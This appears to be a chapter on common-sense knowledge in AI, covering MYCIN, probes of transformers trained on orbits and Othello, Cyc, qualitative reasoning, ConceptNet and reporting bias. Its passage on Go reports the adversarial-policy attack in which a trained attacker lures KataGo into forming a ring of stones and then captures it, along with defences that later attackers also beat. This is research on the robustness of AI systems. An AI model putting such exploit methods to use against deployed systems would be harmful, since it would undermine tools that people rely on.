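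Eight outside specialists then judged all ten prescriptions for each case. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
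| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered only ten cases, so it is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The judges often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why MYCIN scored only 65 per cent. For one patient, four judges rejected MYCIN's choice of penicillin because they would have added a second drug, while the other four would have prescribed penicillin alone.

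The test measured how well MYCIN chose drugs once somebody had written a good summary, not whether a busy doctor could use the program safely. The developers had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did.

### The cholera patient

McCarthy described what happened when a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills through fluid loss from severe diarrhoea, so a doctor has to replace the fluid at once.

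The mistake follows from MYCIN's ontology, which included bacteria and drugs but not illness or death. Its rules led from evidence to an organism and from the organism to a drug, and within those terms the advice was sensible. To detect the mistake, the program would have had to represent a patient who gets worse while the drug is working. Using a snapshot of the patient had saved the developers a lot of work, but it left out the hours in which a cholera patient dies. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a section of McCarthy's lecture, points out that MYCIN made no predictions. A doctor could not ask it what would happen if she gave the patient penicillin, or when the patient might go home.

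A programmer could correct the advice for cholera by adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids, but MYCIN still couldn't work out that some other disease kills faster than its treatment can act. Someone would have to anticipate each such disease and write a rule for it.

McCarthy called systems like this brittle. A brittle system fails suddenly just outside the situations it was built or trained for, usually without detecting the failure. When a user entered a bacterium that was not on MYCIN's list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program replied "unrecognized response", and the user could see that something was wrong. The failure on cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN recognised the word and gave an answer that looked like any other. McCarthy also entered a sample from a male patient as amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN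 accepted this, even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant.

The rules were also hard to use for anything except consultations. The developers found that a knowledge base good enough to treat patients was not good enough to teach students, contrary to what they had assumed. A MYCIN rule often went straight from A to B where a specialist might reason through two intermediate causes. The rules also had the same form whether they recorded a cause, a definition or a coincidence. The program gave good advice without these distinctions, but students needed them to make sense of the rules.

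The fact that colliding objects make a noise has many more uses than a rule in a narrow expert system. McCarthy noted that people can use it to make, avoid or explain a noise, or to predict that a dog will hear an intruder walking on gravel. This is the kind of general knowledge that the Breadth Hypothesis calls for and that Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down by hand.

### A network that predicts orbits

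Neural networks learn from training rather than from a specialist's rules, so they might acquire more reusable knowledge. Kepler worked out the shapes of planetary orbits in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with laws that also apply to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's laws.

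The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges, so a position became a pair of symbols, or tokens. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 20 billion tokens. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

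Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. A learner that has seen only a few examples has to guess about the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its guesses on a new task should depend on the quantities that matter in that theory.

The method is easiest to follow with the board game Othello, which Vafa and colleagues also studied. They started with networks that had learned to predict the next move in a game, and then proceeded as follows:

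1. They gave every possible board a random label, either 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board therefore got the same label.
2. They trained a copy of the network on 100 examples of move sequences and their labels.
3. They recorded which labels this copy predicted for other sequences.
4. They repeated the process with 100 sets of random labels.

A network that uses the board should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same board. Across the 100 repetitions, it should also often predict different labels for sequences that lead to different boards. The probe scores both tendencies from 0 (no better than an uninformative network) to 1 (perfect). It doesn't check whether each prediction is correct, because 100 examples don't determine the labels of boards missing from them.

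Before this test, the networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. Yet the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained another of the networks to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

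For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of a model that had direct access to these quantities, and the two matched poorly. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

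They also trained the network further to predict the force of gravity. Given the correct forces for 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Four other samples each gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. A model that had the true masses and positions yielded the correct law every time.

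The probe is limited because researchers have to choose a theory to test for. A low score shows that the network does not generalise according to that theory, but not what the network does instead.

### Getting Newton out of a transformer

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. With 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, the network starts with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. It has to learn this from examples, and the original network learned it only roughly. A circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

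Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the training data fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong positions.

They then varied how many past positions the network was given and checked which physical quantities they could read from its internal activity. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. In effect, the network given 100 positions fitted a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did, while the one given two worked from the force, as Newton did.

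The curve-fitting network made the more accurate long-range predictions, so the training rewarded the shallower solution. Better prediction may therefore not lead to deeper understanding.

The result is encouraging about what transformers can learn, but it relied on prior knowledge of physics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the sun is pulling it, so the method would not work as well if the sun's mass were unknown. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network would use the force on a new task, and being able to read off the force from the network does not prove that it would.

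### Proteins and Go

Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, which is useful for designing drugs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of these programs had learned the physics behind the fit. One example was a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the protein's sequence to remove the chemical groups that hold ATP in its pocket. In another version, they filled the pocket with bulky groups that left no room for ATP.

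Either change should stop ATP from binding there. The programs mostly kept placing it in the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. These programs always place the molecule somewhere, so doing so is not in itself a mistake. But overlapping atoms are physically impossible, and the unchanged position suggests that the programs were relying on memorized examples of similar proteins. They can still be very accurate for proteins like those in their training data, but a drug designer often wants to know what a change to the pocket would do.

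Go programs have a different weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

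The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well in general. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the ring. Even after playing an enormous number of games against itself, KataGo had not learned a general way to tell whether a ring of stones was safe.

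### When a narrow tool is enough

Arguably, a narrow tool doesn't need to know anything else. A tide table is useful to a sailor even though it contains nothing about the moon. The orbit network would be good for predicting orbits, and KataGo is excellent for practicing Go with if you aren't trying to trick it.

McCarthy partly accepted this argument. He thought MYCIN worked reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. A doctor would presumably know that a cholera patient needs fluids and look elsewhere for how to give them. When McCarthy asked specialists whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was far from ready because it could not detect cases beyond its limits.

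They disagreed partly about the doctors. MYCIN's narrowness does little harm if its user would notice bad advice. But the people who most need an expert program often know the least about its subject, so they are the least likely to notice. The same problem arises if a hospital connects the program directly to its drug orders, so that no one reads the recommendation first.

A narrow tool is also not enough when someone uses it for a new task, as MYCIN's developers did when they tried to teach students with its rules. Its accuracy on the old task is poor evidence of how well it will do on the new one. Accuracy against ordinary opponents is equally poor evidence of how a system will do against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. KataGo's record against human players did not show that an amateur could beat it in 14 out of 15 games.

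## Writing everyday science by hand

MYCIN's developers wrote down what specialists knew about infections, but other researchers tried to write down what everybody knows, such as that puddles dry up and that string goes slack. Hayes had asked for a thorough, detailed, dense and uniform theory of everyday physics, and in 1984 Lenat started the Cyc project to cover everyday life as a whole.

### Physics without numbers

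A child expects a puddle to dry without knowing the depth, humidity and wind figures that an engineer could use to estimate how long it will take. Qualitative reasoning is the branch of AI that tries to draw such conclusions from very little information. *Qualitative Reasoning* (Forbus, 1996) gives the example of a kettle on a stove. A program can store whether the water is hotter or colder than its freezing point, its boiling point and the stove, without storing its temperature in degrees. Those comparisons determine whether the water is freezing, boiling or taking in heat, which is most of what a person needs to know to make tea.

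Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, published qualitative process theory in 1984. The theory explains physical change by processes such as flowing, boiling and freezing. A programmer describes each process once, in general terms, and the program applies the description wherever it fits. The description of freezing has four parts:

- The participants are the things involved, here a liquid and the substance it consists of.
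- The conditions determine when the process is active. Freezing is active when the liquid is colder than the substance's freezing point.
- The direct influences are the quantities that the process itself raises or lowers over time. Freezing raises the amount of solid and lowers the amount of liquid.
- The qualitative proportionalities record which way one quantity changes with another. The colder the liquid, the faster it freezes.

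In symbols, the influences and the proportionality are:

I+(amount of solid, freezing rate)

I−(amount of liquid, freezing rate)

freezing rate Q− temperature

I+ and I− mean that the amounts grow or shrink at the freezing rate. Q− means that the freezing rate goes down when the temperature goes up, but it doesn't specify by how much or whether anything else affects the rate.

Several processes often act on the same quantity. If someone pours water into a leaky bucket, the pouring raises the level and the leak lowers it, and the program can't determine whether the bucket is filling without information about which flow is faster. Forbus considers this ambiguity useful. If a car is coming towards you and slowing down, it may or may not hit you, and knowing that both are possible is a good reason to look again or step aside. The program also has to assume it has found every process at work,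 which is more awkward because a missed process could reverse the result.

### Rainwater in a pan

*Elementary School Science as a Cognitive System Domain* (Crouse and Forbus, 2016) describes a program that answers two questions from a science exam for American fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. On a hot summer day, heavy rain leaves two centimetres of water in a plastic pan on a picnic table, and four hours later the water is gone. The children have to choose whether condensation, evaporation, precipitation or erosion removed it, and whether it would have disappeared faster, more slowly or in the same time on a cool day.

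The program starts with a description of some liquid water touching some air, both of them hot. It looks for processes whose participants and conditions fit, and then for one that lowers the amount of liquid. In simplified form, evaporation has these effects:

I−(amount of liquid, evaporation rate)

I+(amount of vapour, evaporation rate)

evaporation rate Q+ temperature

Condensation and precipitation would add liquid, and erosion wears away soil and rock, so the answer is evaporation.

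For the cool day, the program makes a second description in which the water and air are cool, and matches it part by part with the first. It then works backwards:

1. It checks whether it already knows how the two evaporation rates compare. It doesn't.
2. It looks for something the evaporation rate depends on and finds temperature.
3. It compares the temperatures. A programmer has recorded that cool things have a lower temperature than hot ones.
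4. Since the evaporation rate falls with temperature, the water disappears more slowly.

The program never uses the depth of the water or the four hours, and it can't calculate how much longer the water would last. It also wouldn't account for the possibility that a dog drank the water unless someone had put a dog in the description.

Crouse and Forbus wrote these descriptions by hand. The hot air is in the exam, but a person had to work out that the water was touching the air and would be hot too. MYCIN relied on its doctors in much the same way.

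### What was on the exam

Crouse and Forbus sorted all 245 questions from six New York State fourth-grade exams, set between 2004 and 2011.

| Type of question | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard qualitative | 31 | 13% | Would the rainwater disappear more slowly on a cool day? |
| Extended qualitative | 38 | 16% | Which of two ramps is it harder to push a weight up? |
| Patterns | 36 | 15% | Put the stages of an animal's life in order |
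| Visual | 55 | 22% | How often does this graph show the deer population falling? |
| World knowledge | 85 | 35% | Which can a child inherit: scars, long hair, a broken leg or blue eyes? |

They then tried to answer the 31 standard questions. They started with ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, which already contained many of the necessary concepts. They added eight processes (precipitation, evaporation, erosion, freezing, melting, birth, death and growth) and models of things like floating, friction, magnetism, and predators and prey. They also had to tell the program that smooth things are less rough than rough ones. This took about two months, and the program then answered all 31 questions correctly.

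The perfect score shows that qualitative process theory can express what these questions need. It doesn't show how the program would do on next year's exam, because Crouse and Forbus could see these questions while they filled the gaps in its knowledge. Two months for 31 questions is more than a working day per question, although a description of melting, once written, can be reused for later questions about ice.

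Crouse and Forbus also tried a few of the exam's harder, extended questions, and general principles alone were not enough to answer any of them. In one question, a child sees drawings of a piece of land before and after a company builds apartments there, and must name one good and one bad effect on the organisms living in the area. The child has to notice that there are fewer trees, know that birds and squirrels live in trees, and realise that the new bird feeders provide food. Anyone could write these facts down in a few minutes, but the next question would need different ones. Later programs that learned from text did well on similar exams without anyone writing the facts down for them.

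### Snowboarding as a kind of motion

Forbus later tried to get more use out of each process model. In *Building Domain Theories for Commonsense Reasoning from Language-Grounded Ontologies* (2023), he proposed attaching a few models to a very large ontology. He used NextKB, a freely licensed knowledge base that his group had built mainly from the public part of Cyc. It has over 82,000 concepts, 700,000 facts and a dictionary of 190,000 words.

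NextKB arranges its concepts in a hierarchy, in which snowboarding, for example, is a kind of motion. Forbus looked for an existing concept that matched each process model and linked the two. He called the matching concepts anchor concepts. Every concept below an anchor inherits its model, so a programmer's description of motion also applies to snowboarding.

| Process model | Concepts below the anchor | Words connected |
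|---|---|---|
| Motion | 355 | 170 |
| Heat flow | 44 | 50 |
| Floating | 34 | 14 |
| Liquid flow | 26 | 15 |
| Friction | 21 | 22 |
| Precipitation | 14 | 21 |
| Boiling | 5 | 3 |
| Evaporation | 0 | 1 |

The concepts added under motion include parkour, flying by flapping wings, and snowboarding. Those under liquid flow include drinking, which brought in words such as "slurp" and "quaff". Those under heat flow include baking, grilling, and global warming. Nothing was added under evaporation, because NextKB has no concepts for particular kinds of evaporation.

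In NextKB, snowboarding inherits from motion the facts that something moves, that the movement has a start and an end, and that the moving object has a velocity. But NextKB does not record that people usually snowboard on snow or ice, so a program using it could not infer that a warm week might spoil a snowboarding trip. Someone would also have to attach further models to more specific kinds of motion, since sliding involves friction and flapping wings takes energy.

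Some of the matches are poor. The precipitation model describes falling liquid, but it is also matched to hailstorms. The closest match for "physical object" covers 42,339 concepts, including the space under a coffee table. The method increases breadth with little effort but adds very little about each activity. Forbus expects instruction, experiments or more work by hand to supply the rest.

### One large theory or many small ones

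Hayes wanted a committee whose members would each write the theory of one area, such as liquids, and meet occasionally to fit the parts together. The committee never met, and perhaps a dozen researchers ever did the kind of work he had in mind. The size of the job put people off, and it was unclear what belonged in the theory. People disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about how the world works. Hayes once took part in a two-hour debate about whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. Researchers who have studied physics also can't easily tell which of their beliefs came from school.

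Much everyday knowledge is also hard to put into words. Most people can see that a bump on a screw's thread will cause more trouble than a small pit, but few could describe the shape of a screw precisely enough for a program to reach the same conclusion.

Davis, who came up with the staked plant example, worked on microworlds instead. A microworld is a simplified model of a small range of physical behaviour, such as rigid objects that move without overlapping. The researcher collects conclusions that everyone would find obvious and checks that the model supports them. This avoids arguments about what people really believe, because the model only has to give the same answers as people.

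However, microworlds are hard to combine. In Davis's theory of cutting, a blade removes whatever material it passes through, and the object comes apart when nothing connects the pieces. In Davis's theory of string, a string is a thin tube of fixed length with a circular cross-section everywhere. A string cut halfway through has a notch, so its cross-section is not a circle there, and the theory of string doesn't allow it. Davis could get around this by assuming that a string parts as soon as the blade enters it. The combined theory then correctly predicts two shorter strings for a complete cut, but it is wrong about a string that someone stops cutting halfway.

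This would be less of a problem in a single large theory. Hayes wanted every statement to be true of the everyday world as a whole, so a correct statement about string would remain correct after someone added statements about knives. That requirement makes each statement harder to get right in the first place. Microworlds are easier to write but hard to evaluate, since hardly anyone needs a program that can reason only about cutting.

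Davis still thought microworlds were the most promising method, although he suspected that a program with common sense would eventually need something like Hayes's single theory. Engineers can often manage with several incompatible models. To calculate the tides, they first treat the Earth and Moon as points, then the Earth as a solid body with oceans. They have learned when each simplification is safe, but a program dealing with everyday life would have to work that out for itself.

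Any theory made of general principles, large or small, may also leave out most of what people use. In *Dark Knowledge in Qualitative Reasoning*, Forbus and Gentner suggest that people rely mainly on memories of particular cases and apply them by analogy. Someone who has made a full bath overflow by sitting down in it will be careful with the next one, without needing a theory of displaced water. This is a hypothesis, and they call for more research on it. If it is right, a program would need an enormous number of experiences as well as principles, and Forbus and Gentner warn that entering descriptions by hand "does not scale very far".

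### Cyc

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write common sense down. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, entering both its facts and the knowledge its writers assumed readers already had. One example is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To infer this, a program needs the facts that people react only to events they have heard of, that the dead don't hear of anything, and that news about famous people reaches their old enemies. Fame matters here because nobody would expect Wellington to hear about the death of someone obscure, such as Napoleon's barber.

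The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding them at a paragraph a day would take 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade. In 1985 each article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new entry for every ten articles, because the basic knowledge would already be in place.

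*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that the project had used 2,000 person-years by 2023, about 13 times the estimate. People had written tens of millions of entries by hand, while Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected about a million. The comparison is rough because the team had given up working through the encyclopedia long before then.

Cyc's staff looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", it refers to the barn. A staff member would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". Staff also recorded that a horse has only one head and keeps it for life.

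The staff saved a lot of labour by generalising. They used the biological classification of species and a single rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Otherwise, they would have needed around a hundred million entries to record that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning by asking whether a mother is smiling as she sees her daughter take her first step. Cyc has rules that a daughter is a person's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the mother is not smiling, combines the rules step by step until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that she is smiling.

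Each of these rules is only usually true, so together they produce a good argument but not a proof. If an argument needed six rules, each independently right 95 per cent of the time, all six would hold 74 per cent of the time. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. Even if each step were 99 per cent reliable, all hundred would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong in this way.

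A general method for drawing logical conclusions was also far too slow with so many rules, so the team wrote special-purpose ones. One of these stores every chain of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such methods in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023, so a project meant to escape the limits of narrow programs came to depend on a large collection of narrow procedures. Lenat revealed that the general method had run out of time on over a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier.

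Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for finding patients for studies at the Cleveland Clinic. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each one. But staff had to add new medical knowledge first, so this is weak evidence that common sense alone made Cyc useful.

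Outsiders have mostly judged the project harshly. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a "catastrophic failure". In *Cyc*, an essay on the project's history, Yuxi Liu puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. According to an extract in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. Lenat and Marcus present Cyc as a working example of abilities that language models lacked in 2023, but Lenat was hardly neutral, having led the project for four decades.

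The dispute is hard to settle because of Cyc's secrecy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed design may be one reason. Cyc fell short of its original aims. Its builders had hoped that a large enough store of common sense would make new knowledge easy to add and keep other programs from failing in unexpected situations, but the public record does not show that Cyc did either on a large scale.

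### ConceptNet takes an IQ test

ConceptNet, a cheaper and more open project, grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which collected everyday facts from volunteers on the web. It stores each fact as two concepts linked by a relation, for example that a wheel is part of a car or that people use a car for driving. Writing such a fact takes no training in logic. *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) reports more than 21 million of these links, but 18.1 million of them came from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, so most of the collection is closer to vocabulary than to everyday physics.

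In 2013, researchers in Chicago announced how an older version, ConceptNet 4, had scored on the verbal part of an IQ test for children aged four to seven. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The researchers wrote short programs that turned each question into a list of concepts, and ConceptNet returned the fact most strongly associated with that list. A psychologist on the team scored the answers using the test's own guide. On each part of the test, the average child scores 10, and about two thirds score between 7 and 13. The real questions are secret, so the examples here are the researchers' own.

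| Part of the test | Example | ConceptNet's score at age four |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | What are a pen and a pencil both? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it, it is square, and you can open it. What is it? | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100, the average, when measured against four-year-olds, but 88 against five-year-olds and 72 against seven-year-olds. The result also depended on which three parts of the test the researchers counted. With the best three, ConceptNet did better than 79 per cent of four-year-olds, and with the worst three, better than 21 per cent.

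ConceptNet did well when one stored fact answered the question. "Why" questions were harder because the program had to pick out a relevant reason but could only look for strong associations. It correctly answered that people shower to become clean, but when asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, it replied with something about a box. When asked where food goes when you swallow it, it chose the refrigerator. Given three clues describing a lion, including that it was a big yellowish-brown cat, its first two guesses were "dog" and "farm". It also answered "blue" to almost every question about colour until the researchers wrote a special routine to prevent this.

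Even the 7 for comprehension somewhat overstates ConceptNet's performance. It earned only two points on that part before the researchers adjusted for age, so the 7 probably reflects how few points four-year-olds earn on it.

A university press release, Galatzer-Levy's *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* (2013), announced that the system was about as smart as an average four-year-old. Ohlsson and colleagues warn against this conclusion. In the press release, Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said that such uneven scores in a child might be a sign that something was wrong. An IQ test for children predicts other abilities because children who can define "house" can usually do many things that the test leaves out, but nobody had shown that this was true of ConceptNet.

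The researchers had also hoped to test Cyc, but could get it to answer only a few of their practice questions. They thought this might be because they lacked training with Cyc, and that experts might have done better. Still, a commonsense knowledge base has a serious drawback if ordinary computer scientists can't get answers out of it.

### Reasoning that people can check

Hand-built systems still have one clear advantage. Cyc can list every step of an argument, along with the source of each fact and rule it used. If it wrongly concludes that a mother is smiling, someone can find and correct the rule responsible, and the correction will apply to every later argument that uses the rule.

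Such a record makes a false rule much easier to find than a missing one. A doctor reading MYCIN's reasoning about the cholera patient would have found no false step, and could have noticed what was missing only by already knowing it.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc's kind of reasoning with language models, so that each could check the other. A language model's claim is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and a logical system's conclusion is suspect if it has hardly any counterpart in what people have written. Some of the failures they cited are out of date, such as ChatGPT's inability to tell whether Romeo dies during the play. But a hospital or a court may want reasons it can check even from a model that rarely makes mistakes.

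*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* considers the same list of requirements but criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex. It argues instead for goal-directed reasoning, which works backwards from a question, as MYCIN did.

Language models might also take over some of the work that people used to do by hand. Forbus thinks they make poor knowledge bases, because their training rewards plausible text rather than correct reasoning, but he expects them to help programs read a wider range of texts. For instance, a model could turn the story of the rainwater into the formal description that Crouse and Forbus had to write themselves. The translation would need checking too, because if the model left out that the water was touching the air, the program would find no evaporation even though every step of its reasoning was valid.

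## Broad knowledge learned from text

Cyc's staff spent decades entering facts such as "animals have heads". Language models pick up facts like these as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Developers collect far more text than any child hears and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty.

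Suppose a story reads, "She left the ice cream in the car all afternoon, and when she got back it had", and the next word is "melted". A model that gave "melted" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.7. Knowledge that ice cream melts when it is warm, that parked cars heat up and that an afternoon is long enough improves the prediction, although the story states none of this. A crude tendency to predict "melted" somewhere after "ice cream" also improves it. Training rewards both, so a right answer could come from either.

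People mention ice cream, cars, weather and disappointed children in the same paragraph, so the text already contains the combinations of topics that collections of separate expert programs couldn't handle. Nobody has to define desserts and cars as domains in advance or write a rule to connect them. The model also stores everything in one form, a single set of numbers, which is a rough version of the uniformity Hayes wanted.

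Language models reversed the usual order by becoming general before they became expert. MYCIN and KataGo became expert in one domain and never broadened. ChatGPT was already general in 2023, when Morris and colleagues still placed it at their lowest level of performance. Later language models became expert in particular subjects.

Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, concede that their field, which works on hand-written knowledge, has not kept pace with machine learning. They add that researchers arguably still can't fully represent the fact that birds normally fly but penguins normally don't. They nevertheless think that any general theory of intelligence will need explicit statements of knowledge. Brian Cantwell Smith, the critic of Lenat and Feigenbaum, had formulated a strong version of this view, in which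 every intelligent system contains structures that outsiders can read as statements of what it knows, and those structures drive its behaviour. Delgrande and colleagues leave open whether Smith's version is true. Language models are hard to reconcile with it, since nobody can point to a line in one that reads "penguins don't fly".

### School science exams

In 2014 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle started Project Aristo to build a program that could answer grade-school science questions. In a public contest two years later, the best program correctly answered about 60 per cent of multiple-choice questions for eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14), compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

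By 2019 Aristo, which built on the language models of the time, scored more than 90 per cent on New York's eighth-grade science exam and over 83 per cent on the twelfth-grade exam, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019). The contest used different questions, so the rise from 60 to 90 per cent is only a rough measure of progress. Both of Aristo's scores also leave out written answers and questions with diagrams, so they are not marks for whole exams. Crouse and Forbus had classed 22 per cent of the questions on the fourth-grade exams as visual. Still, they had needed two months of work by hand to answer 31 questions.

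### What examiners don't ask

Ernest Davis had objected to these exams before Aristo passed them. Examiners want to know which pupils have studied, so they have no reason to ask about things that everyone knows. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) gives the example of a fourth-grade question that asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. A child must have learned the word "erosion" to answer, but a program can search the web for the phrase and find dozens of pages that define erosion.

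Davis proposed a test called SQUABU, for "Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding". Any ten-year-old in a developed country should find the basic version easy. He chose questions that he expected to be hard for the programs of 2015:

| Question (shortened) | Why Davis expected difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can you fold a watermelon? | Nobody bothers to write that it is impossible |
| Sally's favourite cow died yesterday. When will it be alive again? | Large knowledge bases often neglected time |
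| George spilled a little bleach into his milk. Can he drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow the bleach? | The facts about poisons and about mixed liquids are in separate sources |
| Did Mary's canary have ancestors that were alive in 1750? | The argument runs through an unknown number of generations |
| If you tear a page out of a white book, what happens to an identical black book? | The answer is too obvious for anyone to discuss |

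If every strange question had the answer "impossible", a program could learn to always say so. Davis therefore also asks whether you can put a tomato on top of a watermelon, which is possible but so pointless that few people will have written about it. In another pair of questions, Joe shakes a tightly closed jar and puts it back on the table. The peanuts are in the jar in one version and on the table in the other. The two questions share nearly all their words, so a program that relied on loose associations between words would tend to give the same answer to both.

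Davis is right that a good exam mark is weak evidence of this kind of knowledge. But he expected the questions to be hard because he also assumed that a program can't easily learn what nobody writes down. That assumption was reasonable when programs mostly looked up stored statements, as with ConceptNet, but it proved wrong for language models. Davis did acknowledge that programs might be able to answer some of the questions within ten years, such as whether the horses of a farmer who died 200 years ago are still alive.

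A leading chatbot now answers all of these questions correctly. This alone is weak evidence, because Davis's paper has been online since 2015 and the questions were probably in the chatbot's training text. New questions of the same kind are a better test.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is people's tendency not to write down what everyone already knows. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in a very large collection of English text and found "murdered" more often than "breathed" or "blinked", even though murder is rare and an adult blinks more than ten thousand times a day. A program that used the frequency of words to estimate the frequency of events would wrongly rank murder as more common than breathing or blinking.

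Colours have the same problem. Suppose people see 1,000 bananas and mostly mention the colour when it is unusual. With made-up but plausible figures, the result might be:

| Colour | Bananas seen | How often people mention the colour | Written mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Green | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Brown | 20 | 50% | 10 |

90 per cent of these bananas are yellow, but only 9 of the 39 written mentions (23 per cent) are of yellow ones. A program that counted mentions would rate bananas as usually green. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

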